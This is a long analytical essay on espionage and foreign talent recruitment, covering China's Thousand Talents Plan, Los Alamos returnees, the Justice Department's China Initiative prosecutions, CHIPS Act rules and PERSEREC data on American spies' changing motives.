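Strider's most troubling example begins with Zhao Yusheng, a staff scientist with a Q clearance, which gives access to top-secret nuclear weapons information. In 2004 and 2005 he led a project on very hard materials for the noses of warheads that burrow into the earth. He Duanwei, who had worked under him as a postdoctoral researcher, returned to China in 2006 and filed a defence patent on similar technology the next year. Strider thinks he "likely leveraged or replicated" the Los Alamos research. The subject and the dates make that plausible, but they don't show he used anything secret. Zhao had described the military promise of such materials in a Los Alamos journal in 2004, so a reader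 could have had the same idea.

Another former staff scientist, whom Strider does not name, seems to have worked for the US and Chinese militaries at the same time. Between 2009 and 2015, this person received about $1.8 million from the US Army and Air Force for research on advanced materials. While doing that work, the scientist held a Thousand Talents post at a Chinese university with close military ties and ran a 390 million yuan project there for China's Central Military Commission. Whether this was a betrayal depends largely on what the American funders knew.

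Strider's evidence does not show that any classified information reached China, and the company says it is not suggesting that anyone named in the study did anything illegal. Zhao is the only returnee it identifies as having held a Q clearance. Of the 162 returnees, 147 were postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars with no access to the most sensitive work, though Strider argues that they could still pass on useful technology. Strider also cannot say how many of the 162 went into weapons research. Outside Chen's university, it found at least 13 who had worked for defence organisations or on research those organisations sponsored, and at least seven with ties to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. These are minimum figures because countries tend to hide such work.

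The dates also suggest that China did not recruit these people directly from a weapons laboratory. Chen had moved to Johns Hopkins University by 2001 and returned to China in 2005, before the Thousand Talents Plan existed. Shan left Los Alamos in 1998 and joined the plan in 2011. Zhao left in 2010 for a university post in Nevada, which also required a Q clearance, and joined the plan six years later. Career offers may well have brought all three to China, but by then much of what they had learned at Los Alamos was years old.

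Strider is less careful in its advertising than in its study. A promotional page, *Los Alamos to the PRC*, refers to "covert recruitment" and "a hidden network", although the company found the network in public sources and the Chinese authorities had publicised many of the awards.

### What Turab Lookman was convicted of

On 6 June 2018, a counterintelligence investigator from Los Alamos asked Turab Lookman, who had worked at the laboratory for about 20 years, whether the Thousand Talents Plan had recruited him or whether he had applied for a job with it. He said no, but the plan had recruited him, and he had applied and been accepted, for pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court* (2020).

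A grand jury indicted Lookman in May 2019 on three counts of making false statements. In January 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, for his answer to the investigator, and the government agreed to dismiss the other two, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 05* reported. That September a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

Lookman's only conviction was for that lie. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets or joining the plan. The Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos, did not begin barring its scientists from such programs until 2019. His plea doesn't show whether he lied to hide something worse or because he feared for his job.

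His case and You's help to mark where a career offer crossed into crime:

| Conduct | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| Leaving a US post for one in China | Generally lawful, though export controls and secrecy agreements still apply |
| Holding posts in both countries | Often lawful if the US employer and funders knew and agreed; newer rules forbid many such arrangements |
| Lying about a Chinese post to a government investigator | A crime, as in Lookman's case |
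| Taking an employer's trade secrets for a venture in China | A crime, as in You's case |

Prosecutors brought many cases about undisclosed Chinese posts under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022.

### Xu Yanjun and the invitation to lecture

Intelligence officers can use a professional invitation as cover. Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. From at least December 2013 he targeted aviation companies, often by having their experts invited to lecture at a Chinese university. The local engineers who would host a visitor met Xu beforehand to learn which technology he wanted, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Xu*.

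In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received an invitation of this kind. Xu was after the company's fan module for jet engines, made of composite materials, which no competitor had managed to copy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* sets out what followed:

1. In May the engineer gave his talk and met Xu. Xu and others paid his travel costs and a stipend.
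2. After the trip the FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence.
3. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. With GE's help, he received a two-page document bearing a warning that its contents were proprietary.
4. In February he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and they discussed meeting in Europe.
5. On 1 April he travelled to Belgium with cash and photographs of the engineer, and the police arrested him.

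The requests grew as Burkett's account of recruitment would predict: first a talk that many engineers would happily give, then a small document, then a list of everything on the engineer's computer. The engineer had not offered to betray anyone, and nobody knows whether he would have if the FBI had not stepped in. Xu did not always need a willing insider. While his guests were at dinner, he and his colleagues worked to hack or copy the computers the guests had left in their hotel rooms. Xu did recruit insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China, and in 2013 he had one of them plant malicious software on a visiting colleague's computer.

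A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He received 20 years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the sentence. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

Talent recruiters and Xu could send the same first email. But a talent program normally tells recruits which institution is paying them, even if it then asks them to keep the arrangement quiet at home. Xu used aliases, front companies and a university to hide the ministry's role. His method gives security officers good reason to ask about paid lectures, but it doesn't mean that everyone who hosts one is a spy.

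### US rules on talent programs

The Energy Department's 2019 restrictions cover its staff and the contractors who work at its laboratories. They apply to programs run by countries the department considers a risk, including China. Congress went further in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which created the legal category of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program".

The definition has two parts. The first concerns the bargain. A foreign government, or an organisation linked to a foreign country, provides some kind of compensation, which can be cash, research funding, free travel, an honorary title or help with a career, as Northwestern University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* quotes the Act. In exchange, the participant does or accepts at least one of nine things:

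- transferring, without authorisation, non-public information that a US organisation owns or that came from federally funded research
- having to recruit other people to the program
- taking a job or founding a laboratory or company abroad in breach of the terms of a federal research award
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
- doing work that gets in the way of a federal award or substantially duplicates it
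- having to seek research money from the foreign government, to be paid to the foreign institution
- having to leave the US employer or funder out of the acknowledgements
- having to hide the arrangement from the US employer or funder
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the terms of a federal award

Several of these closely match the contracts that the Senate subcommittee had criticised three years earlier.

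The second part covers programs sponsored by a "foreign country of concern" or an entity based in one, as well as institutions and programs on two Defense Department lists. The University of California's staff guidance, *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The definition is ambiguous because "and" joins its two parts. A program might have to meet both tests to be malign, or meeting either one might be enough. On the second reading, a French contract with a secrecy clause could be malign, and so could a harmless Chinese fellowship. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7686*, that would have resolved the ambiguity by deleting the second part and adding "of concern" after "foreign country" throughout the first. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

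Lectures and publications do not normally count as malign programs, nor does other international work that a funding agency has approved. This exemption does not apply if a listed institution or program funds, organises or manages the activity.

Staff of federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent program, and researchers on federal awards may not join a malign one, according to Counsel Stack's *Requirements for foreign talent recruitment programs*. Agencies had until August 2024 to adopt policies requiring applicants to certify that they are not taking part. Agencies must also require institutions to train researchers about the risks. The Energy Department began applying a training requirement to its grant applicants in May 2025.

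The ban on malign programs applies to "covered individuals", which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* (current to early 2026) defines as people who contribute substantially to a federally funded research project and whom the agency has designated. The ban therefore does not cover an engineer at a private company with no federal award. Ding was at Google when he applied to the Shanghai program. For someone in that position, the relevant constraints are the employment contract and trade secret law.

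### Similar offers from other countries

Other governments recruit scientists in much the same way. In 2010 Russia began offering large grants to leading researchers, including many based abroad, to set up a laboratory at a Russian university and spend part of each year there. In May 2025, when many American scientists feared for their funding, the European Union announced 500 million euros to attract researchers from other countries. In 2011 Science reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering prominent scientists about $72,000 a year for a part-time post. They had to list the university as an affiliation, which could raise its international ranking.

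The Saudi contracts seem to have brought mainly prestige, and researchers are expected to move openly under the European scheme. Neither is evidence of a plan to obtain secrets. But a contract from either place could contain the same secrecy clause the Senate subcommittee objected to in China's, and an American employer would know just as little about it. If a contract must meet both tests in the CHIPS Act to count as malign, such a contract normally would not, because neither Saudi Arabia nor any EU member is a country of concern.

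## The case that talent programs are mistaken for espionage

Scientists who join a foreign talent program seem mostly to want a laboratory, money to run it and, for many, a chance to go home. Critics of the American response say investigators mistook this ordinary choice for disloyalty, ruined careers over paperwork and frightened other scientists into leaving. Their main evidence is the Justice Department's China Initiative.

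The small number of prosecutions supports the critics. The Thousand Talents Plan had more than 7,000 recruits by 2017, while the Initiative's prosecutors had charged about 23 academics by late 2021. Even if all 23 had been recruits who stole secrets, which nobody alleged, they would be about one recruit in 300. The true share could be higher, because many recruits settled in China, out of reach of American prosecutors, and some thefts never come to light. But unless it is far higher, an investigator who treats membership as a sign of betrayal will mostly be investigating innocent people.

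### Who accepted the offers

The best evidence on recruits' careers concerns the plan's youth branch. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, Science, 2023) examined scientists who received offers in the branch's first four cohorts, starting in 2011. According to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists*, 339 accepted and 73 declined and stayed abroad.

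The recruits were good scientists, but as a group they had published less than the very best before they returned to China. After returning, they published over a quarter more papers than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas. Most of the gain came in papers that listed the recruit as last author, usually the place for the head of the laboratory. Shi and his colleagues attributed the gain to larger budgets and research teams.

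This fits an ordinary career decision. A young scientist who can't get a laboratory in Boston accepts one in Shanghai and becomes more productive because he now has students and equipment. Stolen knowledge isn't needed to explain the pattern, but it could still be involved, since a count of published papers would miss a recruit who also handed over a former employer's unpublished work. The scientists who accepted may also have differed from those who stayed in ways the comparison missed.

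Recruits had reasons beyond money and laboratories to accept. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* (2023) reported that very few researchers from outside China took up the offers. Family, language and affection for China probably mattered to many recruits.

### What the China Initiative's prosecutors charged

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the Initiative on 1 November 2018, saying "Enough is enough", as Lewis recounts in *Criminalizing China*. His stated targets included economic espionage and covert foreign influence. For universities, the department's task at first was only to draw up a plan for dealing with "non-traditional collectors", its term for researchers and contractors whom the Chinese state might use to gather pieces of information that are harmless separately but valuable together. By June 2020 Christopher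 Wray, the FBI director, was citing more than 2,000 active investigations linked to the Chinese government. Many investigations never lead to a charge, so that figure is a better measure of what the FBI suspected than of how much spying took place.

The Justice Department never defined what made a prosecution a China Initiative case, so three reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database. Two of them, Eileen Guo and Jess Aloe, explained their rules to Kaiser Kuo in *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The team started with the press releases on the department's Initiative web page and looked up each case in federal court records. They then added cases that the page left out but that officials had acknowledged as part of the Initiative, and kept cases that the department had listed and later deleted. By December 2021 the database had 77 cases with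 about 150 defendants, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. The reporters knew it was incomplete, and they had to judge for themselves whether related prosecutions belonged in it.

Only a minority of the cases involved espionage or stolen trade secrets. According to emails the Department of Justice later released, one of the reporters had counted 17 economic espionage cases among 75 on the department's page. The emails also include a separate Bloomberg count of the 50 listed cases that prosecutors had brought or unsealed since the launch. Of those, 20% involved charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft, and 38% were fraud or visa fraud cases against researchers and professors. Most of the rest concerned exports and hacking. Three cases involved charges of classic espionage.

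Marc Raimondi, a former spokesman for the department, objected that the Initiative had never been limited to economic espionage charges. He compared it to the department's ransomware task force, which would count a money-laundering case if the defendant worked with a ransomware gang. The comparison works for illegal exports of military technology or for hackers working for the Chinese state, but less well for a professor who left a Chinese post off a form, because that is a matter of national security only if he was hiding something more serious. Raimondi himself was surprised that the list included the case of a man from Hangzhou whom prosecutors had accused of financing the smuggling of at least 1,500 protected turtles to Hong Kong.

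After the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from its page and added two cases. It called this routine updating, and told congressional auditors that it had removed one case listed in error and others that had ended in dismissal or acquittal. Removing the turtle case was reasonable, but dropping the failed prosecutions made the program look more successful than it was.

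The database's conviction rate understates how often prosecutors won once they had a defendant in court. The reporters found that only about a quarter of defendants had been convicted, and Kuo contrasted this with rates of about 90% in federal espionage and white-collar cases. Much of the gap exists because many of the Initiative's defendants were in China and would never appear in an American court, and other cases were still pending.

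Prosecutors had a poor record against academics. The FBI investigated Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, for two years as a suspected spy. Prosecutors then charged him only with fraud and false statements, for failing to tell NASA about a post at a Chinese university. His trial ended without a verdict, and one juror later said she was horrified by the lack of evidence. In September 2021, after Hu had lost his job, a judge acquitted him, finding that NASA had suffered no harm.

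Of the 148 individuals in the database, 130 were of Chinese heritage. Aloe acknowledged that numbers can't prove racial profiling, because profiling depends on intent. The Chinese state mostly recruits people of Chinese descent, so any program aimed at that recruitment would mostly catch them. But Guo found that the department had not defined the "nexus to China" that brought a case into the program. Without a definition, an agent could treat relatives in China or a visit there as grounds for suspicion.

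### Lieber, Chen and Tao

The three best-known professors in the Initiative's cases faced similar charges, but the evidence against them differed a great deal:

| | Charles Lieber, Harvard | Gang Chen, MIT | Franklin Tao, University of Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | False statements, tax offences, undeclared Chinese bank account | Wire fraud, false statement, undeclared foreign bank account | Wire fraud, false statements |
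| What he allegedly hid | A Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology | Advisory roles and other Chinese ties, on an Energy Department grant application | A post at Fuzhou University |
| Main weakness of the case | None that the jury accepted | The department had apparently not expected him to disclose the ties | No proof that the omission affected any grant |
| Outcome | Guilty on all six counts, December 2021 | Charges dropped, January 2022 | Guilty on four counts, April 2022; courts threw out all four by July 2024 |

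Prosecutors did not accuse any of the three of stealing or passing on secrets.

Lieber, a chemist who works on very small electronic devices, is the strongest example of deliberate concealment. His contract promised up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. He denied to Defense Department investigators that he had taken part in the Thousand Talents Plan. In a recorded interview after his arrest, he told FBI agents that he had brought cash home from China and talked about wanting recognition and the Nobel Prize. His motives appear to have been money and professional pride, ordinary career motives that can lead someone to break the law without any thought of helping a foreign government.

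In April 2023 a judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement and a fine. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* still described his conviction as part of "a case of economic espionage", though prosecutors had never charged him with that crime. In 2025 he took a full-time professorship at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, where he has resumed research on connecting electronics to the brain. His earlier contract hadn't required him to leave Harvard, but after the prosecution he had few prospects in the United States.

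Chen is a mechanical engineer who was born in China and became a US citizen. When the FBI arrested him in January 2021, Andrew Lelling, the US attorney for Massachusetts, said the allegations suggested loyalty to China as well as greed. Prosecutors highlighted about $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology, which funded a collaboration with MIT and was not a payment to Chen. The Wire China noted that his arrest caused outrage on campus, unlike Lieber's at Harvard.

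A year later the government dropped the case and conceded that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. According to AIP, Chen argued that prosecutors had failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the Energy Department did not expect him to report the activities in question. He also blamed the department for not speaking up sooner. An official had inferred national loyalty from an omission that apparently broke no rules.

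Tao, a chemist, is harder to classify. His lawyers said the FBI had used lies from an unreliable informant to obtain a search warrant. The jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because the agencies had received the research they paid for. An appeal court overturned the false-statement conviction because prosecutors had not shown that what Tao left off a university form mattered to any decision by the agencies. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) lists both Tao and Chen among scientists "falsely accused of wrongdoing". That description fits Chen well but goes a little too far for Tao, because the appeal court decided whether the omission mattered, not whether he had been open with his university.

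### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues tried to measure how the investigations affected people who had not been charged with anything. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), which the journal PNAS published in 2023, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers
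- 61% had thought about leaving the United States
- 45% of those who had held federal grants meant to avoid applying for new ones
- 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology

Xie and his colleagues also used the addresses listed in scientists' publications to track moves abroad. Departures by scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative started, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

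The survey is good evidence that the fear was widespread, but its percentages are less reliable. Respondents chose to take part, and worried scientists had more reason to answer. The survey also took place when Chen's and Lieber's cases were in the news. Scientists who considered leaving did not necessarily leave, and the increase in departures coincided with the pandemic, rising Chinese research budgets and offers from the talent programs. The Initiative probably pushed some people out, though nobody has shown how many.

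Some effects reached scientists of other backgrounds. By October 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had contacted universities about 226 scientists in its own inquiries into foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the inquiries began, researchers who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. The research team also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most said their work had suffered, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

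### Concealment and knowledge that nobody can prove stolen

Defenders of the investigations can accept that most recruits are honest and still object to secrecy. A funding agency asks about other posts to check whether someone else is already paying for the same work, or whether the applicant has promised more time than he has. Lieber's contract committed him to working for the Wuhan university at least nine months a year, which would be hard to combine with a full-time job at Harvard. If an applicant leaves such a contract off the form, the agency can't judge whether the conflict matters, and applicants who answer honestly are at a disadvantage.

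The other part of the reply is that theft is often impossible to prove. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for a technology policy institute, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage and names the Thousand Talents Plan as part of it. He concedes that the movement of talent is legitimate and even beneficial. But when scientists carry know-how in their heads, there is no copied file for a prosecutor to find. Some of the researchers whom the NIH investigated allegedly shared confidential grant applications they had received for peer review. Sharing an application this way betrays a colleague's trust, but a prosecutor might struggle to show that a half-formed proposal was a trade secret.

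This explains why there could be more harmful transfers than convictions, but it doesn't show that there were, because we would see the same lack of evidence if the recruits had passed on nothing. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the Science journals, wrote that investigators had found very little evidence of trade secrets going to China. Neote (2021), in *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, noted that none of the academic scientists charged by then faced an economic espionage charge. University scientists also publish most of what they learn, so they often have few secrets to sell, while company engineers such as Xiaorong You have more.

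Lelling still counted the academic cases as successes when professors pleaded guilty to tax fraud or false statements. A guilty plea to tax fraud doesn't establish a more serious crime without other evidence, even though prosecutors sometimes settle for a lesser charge when proving a greater one would expose an intelligence source. By late 2021 Lelling thought the Initiative had gone too far. He told the reporters that scientists had got the message about disclosure and that there was no need to prosecute another 23 academics.

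The record supports clear disclosure rules and penalties for people who knowingly lie, as Lieber did. It gives much less support to treating a talent award as a warning sign of espionage. The critics' weakest point is that they tend to treat every failed prosecution as proof that the defendant had nothing to hide. Tao's case does not prove that about him.

### The end of the Initiative and attempts to revive it

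Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work and that the threat from the Chinese government was growing. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He added that the resulting loss of trust could damage security, because the Chinese government also targets people in those communities.

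Olsen also had his division supervise academic cases and look for evidence that the researcher had acted intentionally, that the omission was material and that the case affected national or economic security. The division would consider civil or administrative penalties instead of prosecution, and would be less likely to charge a researcher who had voluntarily corrected an old form. Chen's case would probably have failed the materiality test. The new approach did not protect people suspected of taking company secrets, such as Ding, whom prosecutors charged in 2024.

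Some members of Congress wanted the program back, and in September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a similar one aimed at the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate did not take it up. House Republicans tried again in 2025 through a spending bill. In March 2025 Nixon Peabody, the law firm that had defended Chen, published an alert titled *US scientists and executives under renewed scrutiny over China ties*. The Justice Department is not known to have restored the Initiative under its old name since then.

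## Whether motives really shifted or only the cases that were counted

The most detailed figures on spies' motives come from PERSEREC's database of Americans who spied. They depend on whom the researchers included and how they counted motives, much as the size of the China Initiative depended partly on which cases officials listed. The database does support a real change since the 1980s. Fewer of the spies who were caught had acted mainly for money, and more had acted out of attachment to another country or cause. But it can't confirm the whole three-stage account, because it leaves out the atomic spies and includes almost nobody who took a company's trade secrets for a foreign state.

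### How PERSEREC counts spies and motives

PERSEREC began the database after the arrest of John Walker and his ring in 1985. Among the reports based on it, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covers 173, and Herbig's 2017 report covers 209. All are US citizens, and most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The researchers also included people who defected, died or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them.

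Several coders worked through press reports, books and other public sources with a shared codebook, without interviewing the spies. They recorded every motive they found evidence for and ranked them when a person had more than one. They ranked Tai Shen Kuo's motives, for example, as money first, then divided loyalties to China, then thrills. Herbig acknowledges that such rankings are subjective. A "sole" motive is the only one recorded for a person, and a "strong" motive is either a sole motive or the highest-ranked of several.

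The 2008 and 2017 reports group people by when they began spying: from 1947 to 1979, in the 1980s, or since 1990. This makes sense for studying motives because it connects the decision to spy with the circumstances of the time. But the newest group stays incomplete for decades, since some of the people who belong in it have not been caught.

### What the 2017 figures show

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
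|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Motives recorded | 100 | 129 | 134 |
| Money, share of motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Money, share of people | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Money as strong motive, share of people | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties, share of motives | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Divided loyalties, share of people | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Unpaid, where payment is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

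In her summary, Herbig writes that money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, down from 41% and 45% in the two earlier groups. But her table shows that these are shares of all the motives recorded, not shares of people. The coders found about 1.5 motives per person before 1980 and two per person since 1990, so money's share would fall even if the same proportion of people wanted money. Counted by person, money was a motive for 60% of those who began before 1980, 78% of those who began in the 1980s, and 55% of those who began since 1990. The difference between the first and last groups is small, given that each had fewer than 70 people.

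Counting spies rather than motives also makes the rise in divided loyalties look larger. Divided loyalties account for 22% of recent motives but influenced 45% of recent spies, compared with about 25% of spies in both earlier periods.

The coders found more motives for recent spies, but it isn't clear whether those spies had more complicated reasons or there was just more to read about them. This makes it hard to interpret the rise in recognition, a category that includes career ambition. Recognition was a motive for two people before 1980 and 18 since 1990, but it was almost never the main one, so the increase could partly reflect more thorough coding. Counting only main motives avoids this problem, because each person has exactly one. The share of spies whose main motive was money rose from 44% to 63% and then fell to 37%.

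Payment is known for 50 of the 67 recent spies, and 68% of those 50 were unpaid. This is weak evidence that they acted from belief. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies had been stopped before they could hand over anything, and only about a quarter had forgone payment out of ideology or divided loyalties. In the 1980s, 60% received nothing, although money was a motive for 78%.

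### Why the 2008 report showed a steeper fall

According to Herbig's 2008 report, money was the sole motive for 47% of people who began spying before 1980, 74% of those who began in the 1980s and 7% of those who began since 1990. These percentages leave out everyone with mixed motives. Only 14 of the 37 people in the most recent group had a single motive, so the 7% is one person. Another nine had several motives, with money the most important. Including them, money was the sole or main motive for 10 of the 37, or 27%, compared with 45% before 1980 and 67% in the 1980s. That is still a large fall, but money had not disappeared as a motive.

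By 2017 the recent group had grown from 37 people to 67, and 25 of them had spied mainly for money. Unless the coders had reclassified some of the original 37, half of the 30 people added had spied mainly for money and only seven mainly from divided loyalties. The share known to have gone unpaid also fell, from 81% to 68%. The 2008 report had therefore exaggerated the turn away from money, partly because it relied on so few people.

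Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that money was becoming more important as a motive over time. They also found that about half of the spies who began in the 1990s cited divided loyalties as their only motive. That group included only about 20 people, so a few new arrests could have changed the proportion substantially.

### Who is missing from the data

The database starts in 1947, when the Truman Doctrine, the Marshall Plan and the National Security Act set the course of American policy in the Cold War. Herbig and Wiskoff put wartime cases in a separate database, so this one leaves out Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both American. Klaus Fuchs would have been left out anyway because he wasn't American.

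Leaving out the war hides what was probably the largest change in motive. The decoded Venona cables contain cover names for some 350 Americans who cooperated with Soviet intelligence, about five times as many people as the database has for 1947 to 1979. A cover name doesn't prove that someone knowingly spied. Herbig and Wiskoff think American agents of that era often acted from idealism, and if most of the 350 did, including them would make belief the leading motive of the 1940s. In the database, money already leads in the first group, with about twice as many people as divided loyalties.

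The database also omits people who were never caught. Unpaid believers may be overrepresented among them because they have no sudden wealth to explain. Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209 people in the database. The database therefore probably overstates how often money was a motive in every period.

From the mid-1970s the US government became more willing to prosecute spies publicly, and new laws made it easier to watch suspects and to handle classified evidence in court. Herbig and Wiskoff believe these changes partly explain why three times as many cases became public in the 1980s. Many of those cases involved inept young servicemen. According to Herbig's 2008 report, 41% of the people who began in the 1980s were stopped before they passed anything on, compared with 9% earlier and 16% later. Some similar men in the 1960s may have been dealt with quietly and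 never entered the database. The peak in spying for money therefore partly reflects an increase in catching and prosecuting people who tried to sell secrets.

The mix of soldiers and civilians changed as well. Herbig and Wiskoff found that, among spies with a single motive, three-quarters of those in the military but only a quarter of civilians had acted for money. About half of known spies were in the military before 1990, compared with about a quarter since then. Even if each group's motives had stayed the same, this change would have reduced the overall share who spied for money. The civilian figure is more useful for thinking about engineers and scientists.

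### Classic espionage on its own

The kinds of crime in the database also changed. Classic espionage made up 94% of cases before 1980, 95% in the 1980s and 78% since 1990. Even the 78% includes seven people who leaked classified information. Of the other cases since 1990, 11 involve only acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and four involve only export violations. Prosecutors used the foreign-agent law more often after 2000, probably because it requires less proof of intent than the espionage statutes. PERSEREC then added a rule for including such cases. Herbig lists the wider range of crimes as one reason divided loyalties became a more common motive, along with easier contact across borders and the growing share of people in sensitive jobs who have foreign ties.

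The obvious check is to recalculate the motives for classic espionage alone, but this can't be done exactly because the appendix lists names, dates and recipients without motives. The published totals do set limits, however. Since 1990, 37 of the 67 people had money as a motive, and 15 of the 67 were not classic cases. If all 15 had wanted money, 22 of the 52 classic spies did too, or 42%. If none of the 15 had, the share is 37 of 52, or 71%. The same method gives these ranges:

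| Classic espionage only | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 70 | 52 |
| Money among the motives | 58–64% | 77–83% | 42–71% |
| Money as strong motive | 41–47% | 61–67% | 19–48% |
| Divided loyalties among the motives | 20–27% | 20–26% | 29–58% |

Whatever the true values within these ranges, money was a less common motive among classic spies after 1990 than in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were more common than in either earlier period, so new kinds of crime can't explain the whole change. But the ranges don't show whether money was less common after 1990 than before 1980.

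A stricter test would also remove the seven leakers, leaving 45 people in the recent group. Money would then be the strong motive for at most 56% of them, which is still below the lowest possible figure for the 1980s. The rise in divided loyalties is less certain, because it would disappear if about 18 of the 22 excluded people had divided loyalties, which is possible but seems unlikely.

Economic espionage had no effect on the recent figures, because only one of the 209 people is classed under it and he is in the earliest group. He is evidently Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer whose spying began in 1979, according to Herbig. The third stage of the common account is largely about people like Chung, but the database includes almost no others like him. It excludes foreign citizens, and the 2017 report stops in 2015, before the cases of Linwei Ding and Xiaorong You.

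### Recruitment by states before 1990

Foreign intelligence services recruited the largest share of Americans who spied in the early Cold War. This doesn't fit the claim that recruitment by states replaced spying for money, because that share should then have grown. Herbig's 2008 figures imply that foreign services recruited about 37% of those who began spying before 1980, 14% of those who began in the 1980s and 23% of those who began later. The 2017 figures put the recent share at about a quarter.

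China was also recruiting Americans long before it had talent programs. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator, began spying for it in 1952 and became one of four Americans known to have made at least a million dollars from espionage. Chi Mak, an electrical engineer at a defence contractor, began passing information to China in 1983, according to Herbig.

The recipients of secrets have changed more clearly than the methods of recruitment. The Soviet Union and its allies were the main recipients until the end of the Cold War. For the period since 1990, Herbig counts 15 attempts or deliveries involving China, nine involving Russia or the Soviet Union, and seven involving Cuba. These figures do not measure open career offers, which need not involve an intelligence service.

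### Cases that break the sequence

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gave his country some of the most important technical secrets of the 1970s, apparently out of nationalism. He worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. That autumn he worked on translations of secret centrifuge designs. He moved to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and was soon running his own enrichment laboratory.

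Khan denied spying. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the verdict was overturned because he had not been properly served with the summons. If the usual account is right, he volunteered out of belief in a cause other than communism. Pakistan also gave him status and a laboratory, as a talent program might today. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but the profits from those sales can't explain why he wrote to Bhutto in 1974.

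Ben-Ami Kadish was a mechanical engineer at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre in New Jersey. He had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. From 1979 to 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents, some about nuclear weapons and the Patriot missile, for an Israeli official named Yosef Yagur to photograph. He took no money at the time, though Herbig mentions hints that someone quietly provided for him later. The FBI did not arrest him until 2008, when he was in his eighties, so any count of spies left him out for more than two decades. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

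Yagur was also one of Jonathan Pollard's handlers. Pollard, a Navy analyst, called himself a loyal Israeli soldier but, unlike Kadish, took a monthly payment. Herbig lists him as recruited, but by most accounts he offered his help to Aviem Sella, an Israeli air force officer he had asked to meet. If he meant what he said about Israel and also wanted the money, he belongs to both of the stages that the common account separates. He was paroled in 2015 after 30 years in prison.

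Ana Montes is the clearest example of someone who spied out of belief in the 1980s, a decade known for spying for money. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a graduate student, according to Herbig's 2008 report, although the 2017 list dates her spying from 1980. At the Cubans' suggestion, she looked for a job with better access and became a Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Colleagues noticed her contempt for American policy in Latin America, but security officials repeatedly cleared her. For at least 16 years, she told Cuba how the United States was spying on it.

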